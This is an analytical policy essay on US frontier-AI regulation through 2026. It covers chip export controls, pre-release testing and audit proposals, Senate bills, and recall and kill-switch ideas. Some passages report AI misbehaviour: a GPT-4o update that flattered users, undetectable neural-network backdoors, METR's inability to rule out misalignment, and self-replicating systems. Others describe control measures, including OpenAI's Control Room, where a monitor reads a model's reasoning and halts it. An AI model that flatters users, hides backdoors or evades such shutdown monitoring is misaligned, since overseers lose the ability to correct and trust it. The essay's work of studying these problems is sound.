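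The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) sensibly justifies the change as bringing remote use into line with the controls on physical shipment. The change also closes a gap that Commerce had left open longer than it needed to. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the abandonment of the Diffusion Rule had left doubt about whether shipments to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence, so in May the bureau had to clarify that they had needed one since 2023.

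### Does a lead leave room for strict rules?

Amodei told the subcommittee that supply-chain controls would give the United States "enough breathing room" to impose rigorous standards on its own companies without losing its lead. If American developers were nine months ahead and mandatory tests delayed each new model by three months, they would still be ahead, and legislators could not reasonably object that safety rules would give China the lead. If they were only two months ahead, the same tests could put them behind.

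The argument holds only if the controls widen the lead and the government uses the extra time for safety. Russell gave a reason to think there was already some time for this in 2023. He had visited China's main AI institutions a month earlier, and he told Blumenthal that Americans had slightly overstated the threat, since Chinese developers were mostly building inferior copies.

The United States now has a large lead in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centres for Epoch AI. They estimated that it had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expected it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In a companion analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's total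 output of compute was roughly 4% of Nvidia's, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one is slower.

Differences in electricity and buildings are too small to explain a gap of that size. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, which is less than 2.5 times as much. These figures include data centres that do not run AI, but they suggest that China is mainly short of good chips.

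One objection is that controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Chinese developers who could buy freely from Nvidia would have less reason to put up with slower Chinese chips and their less mature software. This has happened to some extent. TechNode (2026) reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already serving substantial traffic on Huawei's chips. Every such customer gives Huawei money and helps it find faults.

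The objection is much stronger against a ban on chips alone than against controls on the whole supply chain, which Amodei proposed, because China also needs chip-making machines to produce its own chips. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not catch up, because export controls limit its most important ways of expanding. Selling H200s while withholding the machines could in theory keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, but it would also give them more compute immediately. If a dangerous model could arrive within a few years, as Amodei believed, that extra compute matters more than keeping them dependent.

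But a lead in chips has not produced an equal lead in models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, puts the American lead in models at nine months, up from three to six months. Rented and smuggled chips partly explain why the lead in models is smaller than the lead in chips. The November rule may therefore have a real effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost foreign compute entirely.

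The government has done less with the time. It has repeatedly adopted export controls, but Congress has not passed the mandatory tests that were supposed to follow. Even advocates of the controls now seldom mention the tests. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, defended export controls as a way to preserve American advantages. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Both may be right, but if companies use the lead only to go faster, it does not make anyone safer in the way Amodei described.

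### Model weights and distillation

The third point in the chain is the least regulated by law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the unenforced Diffusion Rule, included a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The bureau formally deleted that control in November 2026. Its licence requirement would have governed a company that wanted to store its model in a foreign data centre, but thieves would have ignored it. Amodei's proposal for mandatory security standards was better suited to preventing theft, but the United States has mostly left such standards to the companies.

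The biggest dispute of 2026 was over *distillation*, a way to take some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This doesn't copy the stronger model, but it gives the developer good training material for much less than it would cost to produce. Even perfect security for the weights doesn't prevent distillation when a company sells its model's answers.

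On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

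The disagreement that matters for policy is over how much distillation helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous, and each side has a reason to favour its answer. The next year will not settle the matter, because, as Parekh points out, Washington and the American companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at once. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

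Companies can limit distillation by checking who their customers are and blocking accounts whose questions follow suspicious patterns. But a patient customer can spread its questions over many accounts, and the questions may look much like those of any business that uses AI heavily.

### Computers that run only safe software

Russell wanted a control that would work even if a dangerous model had already spread. He thought policing the spread of software was essentially impossible, but pointed out that very few companies could make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore wanted to build the control into the hardware.

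Russell proposed that computers run "nothing unless it's known to be safe", whereas an ordinary computer runs any program that hasn't been identified as malicious. He suggested two stages.

At first, the computer would check for a cryptographic signature. An authorised software producer would sign its program with a secret key, and the computer would use a matching public key to confirm who had signed it and that nobody had changed it since. Many web browsers already make such checks, and phones and game consoles often refuse unsigned software. But a signature doesn't guarantee that a program is safe, because an authorised company could sign a dangerous model by mistake, or a thief could steal its key.

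Later, each program would come with a mathematical proof that it was safe, and the hardware would check the proof. George Necula described this technique, *proof-carrying code*, in 1997. The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the computer only checks that each step follows, which is much quicker. Because nobody would need to trust the producer, Russell thought the technique could avoid "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities".

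AI models make both stages harder. A model's weights are data, and the same small program can run a harmless translator or a stolen frontier model, so the hardware would have to check the weights as well as the program. The second stage also needs an exact definition of "safe". Programmers can prove that a program never reads memory outside its allotted area, but nobody knows how to write "will not help anyone make a biological weapon" as a formula, let alone prove it of a network with billions of values. Until researchers can do both, Russell's plan depends on signatures, and somebody has to decide who may sign.

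Those difficulties largely explain why no country has adopted it. The practical obstacles are also severe. Existing computers would still run any program, and people would lose some freedom to write and run their own. A government that controlled the list of authorised signers could also use it for censorship. Russell called the change "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users", and suggested that software companies could speed it up by releasing new versions that ran only on the new machines. Proof-carrying code had not come into wide use in the 26 years before the hearing.

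Every maker of advanced chips would also have to take part, and export controls may make that less likely. If Huawei eventually supplies most of China's AI chips, an American requirement will not cover those chips. American legislators have so far considered a simpler measure, listed by ABC News, under which the Commerce Department would track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places. Tracking a chip's location would not show what it is running.

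### A register of large models

Bengio suggested in his prepared statement that developers should have to register advanced models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though he gave no figure. Russell wanted hardware, and possibly large training runs, to be registered as well. Registration lets officials find out who is training a model, so they can ask for tests or inspect security before it is finished, but it doesn't stop anyone from training one.

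Compute is a convenient basis for regulation because a developer can calculate it before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's dangers. A large training run is also hard to hide. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of that size would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. With 760 chips, the limit in the new remote-use rule, it would take about ten years.

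President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union has moved closer to what Bengio advocated. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Distillation, like better algorithms, makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers may reach a worrying level of ability with too little compute to have to register. The most determined offenders might also not report, or might split the work among several suppliers.

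Officials could catch some of them by comparing the register with records of who owns and rents AI chips. The November 2026 rule may help, since it requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China to identify their end users. Officials won't learn much from it about chips that smugglers have already moved or that Huawei makes in China.

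## Testing and auditing models before release

Chip controls were meant to give the United States time to make its own models safe. Amodei proposed using that time to establish a "testing and auditing regime" for new and more powerful models, and this was his top priority for Congress.

Amodei compared future models to cars and airplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if badly designed. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars and the government mostly steps in afterwards, through recalls, while aircraft makers can't sell a new design until the Federal Aviation Administration has approved it. He was asking for something like the approval required for aircraft.

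### From checkpoints to a pass mark

Amodei wanted testing to begin before a model was finished. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and testers can test a checkpoint much like a finished model. If it shows a dangerous ability, the developer can address the problem before further training makes it worse. If testing happened only at the end, a dangerous model could sit for a long time on the company's servers, where staff could use it and thieves could steal it.

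Two months after the hearing, Anthropic adopted a version of this idea in its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy called for tests each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. A good result is only provisional, though, because later training and access to outside tools can bring out abilities that the test did not show.

More tests would follow before release to customers or the public. Seven companies had promised the White House four days earlier that they would run tests of this kind, so Amodei asked Congress to make testing a legal duty and to require that models pass the tests. Without the second requirement, a company could find a serious danger, describe it in a report and sell the model anyway.

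He did not say what a model would have to do to pass, and that standard would determine which models could be sold. One possible standard is that a model must be unable to help a novice make a biological weapon. By mid-2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could rule out that its best models could give such help, so neither could have sold them under that standard. If the model's safeguards instead had to block such help, both companies could argue that they passed. Officials would then have to decide how many dangerous answers a model could give and still pass.

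Amodei wanted tests to cover dangers to national security first, including the misuse of biology, hacking and radiological materials, because he thought them both close and severe. Later tests could cover bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright, and whether autonomous systems could escape control. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he called testing "a scaffolding on which we can build lots of different concerns". The concerns have less in common than this suggests, because a test for bias measures a model's average behaviour over many ordinary answers, while a test for weapons knowledge needs specialists to look for the worst answer the model can give.

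Amodei told the subcommittee that the testers should include third parties and national security experts in government. Government experts can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, and neither group profits from a product launch. Blumenthal preferred testing by the new federal body he hoped to create. An outside tester whom the company chooses and pays may still have a reason to be lenient. Listed companies also pay their own auditors, but the law sets standards for them and punishes them for approving false accounts. No such law covered AI testers in 2023.

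Amodei acknowledged in writing that rigorous standards might substantially slow AI development, because even developers who put safety first found AI hard to control. He wrote that "this may be a necessary outcome", but hoped that companies would instead race to build the first systems safe enough to meet the standards.

Amodei made this admission in his written testimony but left it out of his oral remarks. Russell told the senators that there was "no real tradeoff between safety and innovation", and Blumenthal said the safety goals would not stifle innovation. Amodei's written testimony was more candid, since tests protect people only if some models fail them, and a developer whose model fails loses at least some time.

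### What tests can miss

Amodei's third recommendation addressed the main weakness of his second. He wrote that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, far behind the testing of cars and aircraft. It was hard to discover everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely, which exposes the public to the danger.

Testing is difficult partly because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. Testers who sample 10,000 conversations at random have about a 90% chance of missing it. They would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they would also have to recognise it. If ten million people each have one conversation a day with the model once it is released, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. Red teams do better than random sampling because they look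 for dangerous behaviour, but they tend to look where they expect to find it.

Russell's prepared statement gave two examples of how tests can mislead. His research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style that would not trouble a human opponent, yet the programs would have seemed superhuman in tests using ordinary games. Other researchers had shown that someone can hide a backdoor in a neural network, so that a specially constructed input makes it produce any output the attacker wants. They found that no amount of testing would reveal some of these backdoors.

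Amodei told Blumenthal that if regulators could not measure the risks, "it'll all be a rubber stamp". He therefore asked for public money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the proposed National AI Research Resource. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops reliable ways to measure things, and Amodei suggested that it oversee the tests. The research resource would give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power, some of which they could use to study how to test models; without it, the companies that sell frontier models would be the best equipped to examine them.

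Anthropic had been making a similar case since at least September 2022, when its co-founder Jack Clark urged the Senate Commerce Committee to support testing and experimental infrastructure for AI (Clark, 2022, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

Federal funding after the hearing was modest. The National Science Foundation started a pilot version of the research resource in January 2024, and Congress provided up to $10 million that year for a new testing institute at NIST. Russell had told the subcommittee that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing artificial general intelligence. That monthly figure is about 1,000 times the institute's maximum funding for the year. He did not expect any agency to match the companies' resources, so he wanted rules that would push the companies to spend more of their own money on safety.

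Measurement was still a problem three years later, because legislators could require independent evaluations but someone still had to develop them. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed and concluded that its most important duties, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depended on prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated.

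### Biosecurity experts and graduate students

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked who should be allowed to test models and whether Congress should set qualifications for testers. Anthropic had spent months working with biosecurity experts on its biology study. Blumenthal recalled Amodei mentioning another company that "basically used graduate students to do the same task", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

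Amodei was sympathetic but declined to criticise any company. He said everyone was still working out how to test, and that a test can seem reliable and later prove worthless "even if you had all the good intent in the world". He agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. In biology, he said, the key had been bringing in world experts and concentrating on a few dangers, but other fields might need a different approach. He therefore cared less about fixed qualifications than about keeping the rules easy to update.

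The later biology trials suggest he was right to be wary of a simple rule. Specialists were needed to recognise that a plausible plan would fail, but researchers could only measure how much a model helps beginners by recruiting beginners. Requiring expertise makes sense for the people who design the tests and judge the answers. Blumenthal drew a different lesson, that companies under commercial pressure can cut corners when a promise leaves the details to them.

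### Russell's burden of proof

Russell started from a principle that he said applied to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches: a provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone may sell it. If the provider could not show this, he said, "so be it." He repeated the principle in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, saying that developers must rigorously demonstrate safety to regulators.

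Russell's proposal sounds similar to Amodei's, but they differ on how to treat a model whose safety is unknown. Amodei would pass a model if competent testers looked for a set of dangers and didn't find them, while Russell would require the provider to have positive grounds for believing the model is safe, beyond an absence of bad results.

Russell told the subcommittee that nuclear regulators had originally accepted reactor designs expected to have one major core accident every 10,000 years, and that the figure had since risen to a million years and then to 10 million. If that standard applies to each reactor separately, a world with 400 reactors would go from an accident every 25 years to one every 25,000. Engineers can calculate such numbers because they understand the materials and the backup systems, but nobody can do the calculation for a language model.

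Russell conceded that nobody could write a test for existential risk alone. He also wrote that nobody could identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to such a risk. There was no approved design that regulators could require, as there is for nuclear plants. He compared existing safety training to a reactor that leaks continuously and often explodes.

Taken literally, his principle would therefore have kept every frontier model off the market. Instead of asking for that, he proposed basic requirements for every system, while acknowledging that a system could meet them all and still do harm. His position was more consistent than Amodei's but harder to turn into a law that Congress might pass.

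### A federal testing institute without the power to block

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring the largest developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. The next month the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, roughly where Amodei had wanted the work done. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine major models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings.

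Government experts ran these tests before deployment, under an arrangement that had not existed a year earlier. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could not stop a release.

In June 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center still had to evaluate dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, which are close to the ones Amodei had put first. However, the change points to a risk in the updatable rules he wanted, because a new administration with different views on which tests are weak could use the same flexibility to drop strong ones.

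Some legislators wanted a firmer basis for the federal role. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for regulation in October 2026 that included federal testing. She had chaired the committee when Clark testified four years earlier.

### Audits in state law and the White House accord

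While a test examines a model, an audit examines the company that developed it, usually by comparing what the company does with what it has promised or what the law requires. An auditor might check whether the company ran the tests it described, who saw the results and whether anyone acted on them. A company that wrote weak rules for itself can pass an audit by following them.

States have gone further than Congress on testing and auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not require an outside audit. An earlier California bill would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws require companies to report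 serious incidents.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028, more than a year after the deadline Amodei set in 2023 for having restraints in place. None of the three laws requires a model to pass an official test before release.

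The White House chose voluntary commitments again. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, two weeks after he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled.

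The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments, since it has dates and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But it shares their main defect, which is that a company can withdraw. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations argued in a letter to the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent, and that the government should set the standards. They pointed out that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

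### What METR could and could not rule out

On 20 October 2026, METR gave a useful example of outside scrutiny. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, based mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk.

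METR's judgment reflects the difference between testing what a model *can* do and testing what it *would* do. If a model repeatedly fails at a task when testers give it every advantage, that is fairly good evidence that it can't do the task. Evidence about how it would behave is weaker, and Anthropic's own pre-release checks gave no warning of the 2026 intrusions.

Developers who argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also have to show this again for each more capable model. If the next model can do what the last one could not, they have to rely on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

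The review also strengthens Amodei's case for outside testers. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Three ways to block a model

Congress was considering several proposals in 2026 that would let someone stop a release. They differ mostly in who has to prove what.

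Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) two years after the hearing. The bill would give the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for the most powerful systems, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to take part and hand over requested material, which could include code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

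The bill's ban applies to developers who refuse to cooperate. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the results were alarming, because the department would only report to Congress and recommend how to regulate such systems. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the duty to supply information and the penalties would amount to regulation in practice, and noted that the bill provides no new funding. Amodei had asked for funding so that testing would not be a formality.

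The second proposal came from John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Klobuchar, who had questioned the witnesses in 2023. They were negotiating a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the proposal would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions. By mid-September they had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests and how much power the government should have.

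Anthropic was privately circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

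| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | Whichever agency ran the tests | The model had not passed |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | The law itself, with the Energy Department running the tests | The developer had not taken part or handed over material |
| Senate duty-of-care draft, September 2026 | The government, subject to challenge in court | The government judged the model unsafe; exact standard undecided |
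| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear, which METR's review suggests will be the usual case. Suppose testers think a new model is probably safe but can't rule out serious misalignment. Russell's principle would keep it off the market. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the developer release it after cooperating. Officials might block it under the duty-of-care draft, and the company would then have to sue. Anthropic's draft would let the company release it, because failing to rule out misalignment falls far short of proving that a catastrophe is imminent.

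### Anthropic's change of position

In 2023 Amodei wanted models to pass tests before release. He told Blumenthal that the best case was for tests to detect dangers in advance, so that there was "basically prior restraint". He used the term with approval, though in American law it refers to the government forbidding speech before publication, which courts rarely allow. The October 2026 draft largely reverses the burden of proof, making release the default and requiring the government to prove its case to a judge.

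Four months earlier, Anthropic had been much closer to its old position. In its framework of 10 June, it called for mandatory independent tests and legal authority to block or delay models that posed catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The risks Anthropic listed were biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development.

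Anthropic also seems to have changed its position on state laws. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June the company urged Congress not to block them without a "rigorous" federal law that dealt with catastrophic risks. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic then said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Involving a court gives companies some protection from officials who might block a product to punish a company they dislike or to help its rival. But the duty-of-care proposal also provides for a judge, after the government has acted, so this protection doesn't require such a high bar. The bar may reflect what the drafters thought Congress would accept, since the draft was meant for negotiation. The word "imminent" is particularly hard to reconcile with Amodei's testimony that some dangers become visible only after wide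 release. By the time officials could show that one was imminent, the model might have been in use for months.

The draft's lack of licensed evaluators also fits poorly with his answer to Blumenthal about expertise. It doesn't contradict him outright, because he had preferred flexible standards to fixed ones, but it could allow testing by the equivalent of the graduate students.

### Where the bills stand

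None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it and seems to have remained there. Solender reported that in September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election.

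Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the planned duty-of-care bill the most likely vehicle for action that year, but also described a dispute over how far it should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the next Congress. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, said the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

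At the start of October, a Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A House draft, the Great American AI Act, resembles the state laws and would add fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

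The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

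## Recall, shutdown and models that cannot be withdrawn

The tests Amodei asked for, like most of the bills that followed, would stop a dangerous model before release. Russell also wanted a power of "involuntary recall" for models already on sale that turn out to do something they should not.

### How a recall would work

Russell spread the proposal over his prepared statement, his opening remarks and his later answers. It has four steps:

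1. The rules list behaviours that no AI system on the market may show.
2. If a system shows one of them, its provider has to report it.
3. The provider must withdraw the system immediately, and may also have to pay a fine.
4. The system can return only when the provider demonstrates that it "will never do that again", in the words of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

Russell's examples ranged from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. ChatGPT had already falsely described an American law professor as guilty of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor as convicted of bribery. In his prepared statement, Russell added systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and suggested a rule against revealing secrets that happened to be in the training data.

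Developers might answer that a language model has no notion of truth and cannot reliably avoid such mistakes, but Russell told the senators that this was "no excuse". Every chatbot of 2023 sometimes made things up about people, however, so the rule as he stated it would have taken them all off the market. Food regulation, which he often used as a comparison, allows traces of some contaminants but none of others. A workable recall law would probably need the same distinction, with a permitted rate for false statements about people and a rate close to zero for help with weapons.

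### The money Russell hoped to redirect

Russell also hoped the threat of recall would make companies spend more of their own money on safety. A company whose product could be pulled from the market would have "a very strong incentive" to understand how its systems work, or to redesign them so that it could understand them.

He told the senators that $10 billion a month was going into start-ups, but his prepared statement implies a lower figure. It cites Ian Hogarth's count of $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023, which is $6.7 billion a month, a third less. That quarter was also unusual, since about half the total was probably Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which press reports put at $10 billion spread over several years.

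Russell's comparison with the National Science Foundation still roughly holds after the correction. The foundation had a little under $10 billion for the year, or about $2.5 billion a quarter, so Hogarth's total was around eight times the quarterly figure, rather than the ten times Russell had said.

The threat of recall gives companies a reason to fix faults, but this incentive depends heavily on faults being reported. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a model and sees a 10% chance each year of a fault that would take the model off the market for three months. The expected loss is $250 million a year, and the company should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. If regulators hear about only one fault in five, the expected loss drops to $50 million, and keeping quiet may cost less than fixing the problem.

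A company will also look for the cheapest way to avoid a recall, which may be a filter that blocks bad answers without showing why the model gives them. Only Russell's last step, showing that the fault will not return, pushes companies to understand their models.

The threat of recall is weakest against the worst harms, because a company can lose no more than everything it has. A disaster that kills a million people therefore costs its shareholders little more than one that kills a thousand. A recall also normally comes after the first violation, which is tolerable if the violation is a false story about a mayor but not if it is a pandemic.

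### Cars, consumer goods and chatbots

American carmakers have been subject to recall rules since 1966. A maker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars for free. If the maker refuses, the agency can order a recall, which the maker can challenge in court. Owners can usually keep driving in the meantime. Russell's version is much harsher because the product is withdrawn first and the provider must then justify bringing it back.

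Blumenthal liked the idea but had seen recalls fail. He and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and he described his frustration that, after a recall, "a lot of consumers didn't do anything about it". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has estimated that about a quarter of recalled cars go unrepaired. The Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that consumers returned or fixed only about 6% of the recalled products they already owned. Blumenthal concluded that recall needed "a cop on the AI beat" to enforce it.

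Enforcement matters for AI too, but his particular worry mostly doesn't apply to a model that runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it from every user at once, including those who haven't read the recall notice.

OpenAI did something like a recall in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update had done well in the company's tests, but it made the chatbot flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI began to reverse it three days after the release, without being ordered to.

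Amodei supported recall as a backstop to mandatory tests. He told Blumenthal that even with such tests, a model would probably pass and then prove unsafe "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly". He therefore thought regulators needed a way to recall such a model or have it modified, which he called common sense.

Recalling a hosted model creates the opposite problem from the one Blumenthal remembered, because customers cannot delay the recall even when they have good reason to. A driver can wait until next week to visit the garage, but a hospital whose software depends on a hosted model would lose access immediately. People also grow attached to chatbots. In his statement, Russell mentioned users who relied on them for emotional contact and suffered when an update changed them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored the older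 model for paying customers within days because so many people complained.

Officials will be under enormous pressure not to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users. The threat of recall therefore becomes less believable as more people use a model, which weakens the incentive Russell relied on. Partial recalls would help. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot driver-assistance system and repaired them with a software update, without taking them off the road. A regulator could similarly order a developer to block a model's answers on virology and leave the rest of it running.

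### Can a provider show that a fault will never recur?

Software that learned its behaviour from data is harder to certify as fixed than a cracked brake hose, because engineers can find the hose, see why it failed and fit a better one. Four months after the Tesla recall, the traffic safety agency opened a new investigation into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

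The problem is even harder with a language model because it accepts any text as input. A developer can train it to refuse the question that caused the trouble, but cannot try every rewording, translation or disguise of that question. Testing alone cannot show that the fault will never recur. Even billions of conversations without a fault cannot rule out a rarer one, and the people most determined to reproduce the fault will not behave like the testers.

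Bengio's warning about closing loopholes only after someone has exploited them also applies to recalls. A recall regime patches one fault at a time, so it suits faults that society can survive several times.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls such arguments an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

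Russell's fourth step, read strictly, would therefore turn most recalls into permanent bans. He might have accepted that, since he wanted companies to move to designs they could understand. A legislature that did not want to ban language models would have to settle for a weaker standard, closer to Amodei's testing regime than to Russell's guarantee. That standard would require a plausible explanation of the cause, a low failure rate when hostile experts try to reproduce the fault, and close monitoring after the model returns to use.

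### The termination obligation

Recall removes a product from sale. Russell's termination obligation, or kill switch, is for stopping a system while it is doing something dangerous. In his prepared statement, he proposed that the shutdown mechanism be "demonstrably effective" and also shut down the system's copies and any other active programs it had created. In his opening remarks, he named breaking into other computers and self-replication as conditions for using it.

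Blumenthal asked whether Congress should make this a condition of testing and auditing, and noted that Microsoft called the same idea "safety brakes". Amodei said it made a lot of sense.

In September 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. Its sponsors had earlier limited this requirement to copies that the developer controlled, after objections from supporters of open release. The change made the requirement possible to meet, but it also excluded the escaped copies that worried Russell most.

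OpenAI built a similar mechanism for itself in 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alert or send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time that job tries to run the model, the computers that generate the output check its permission and block it.

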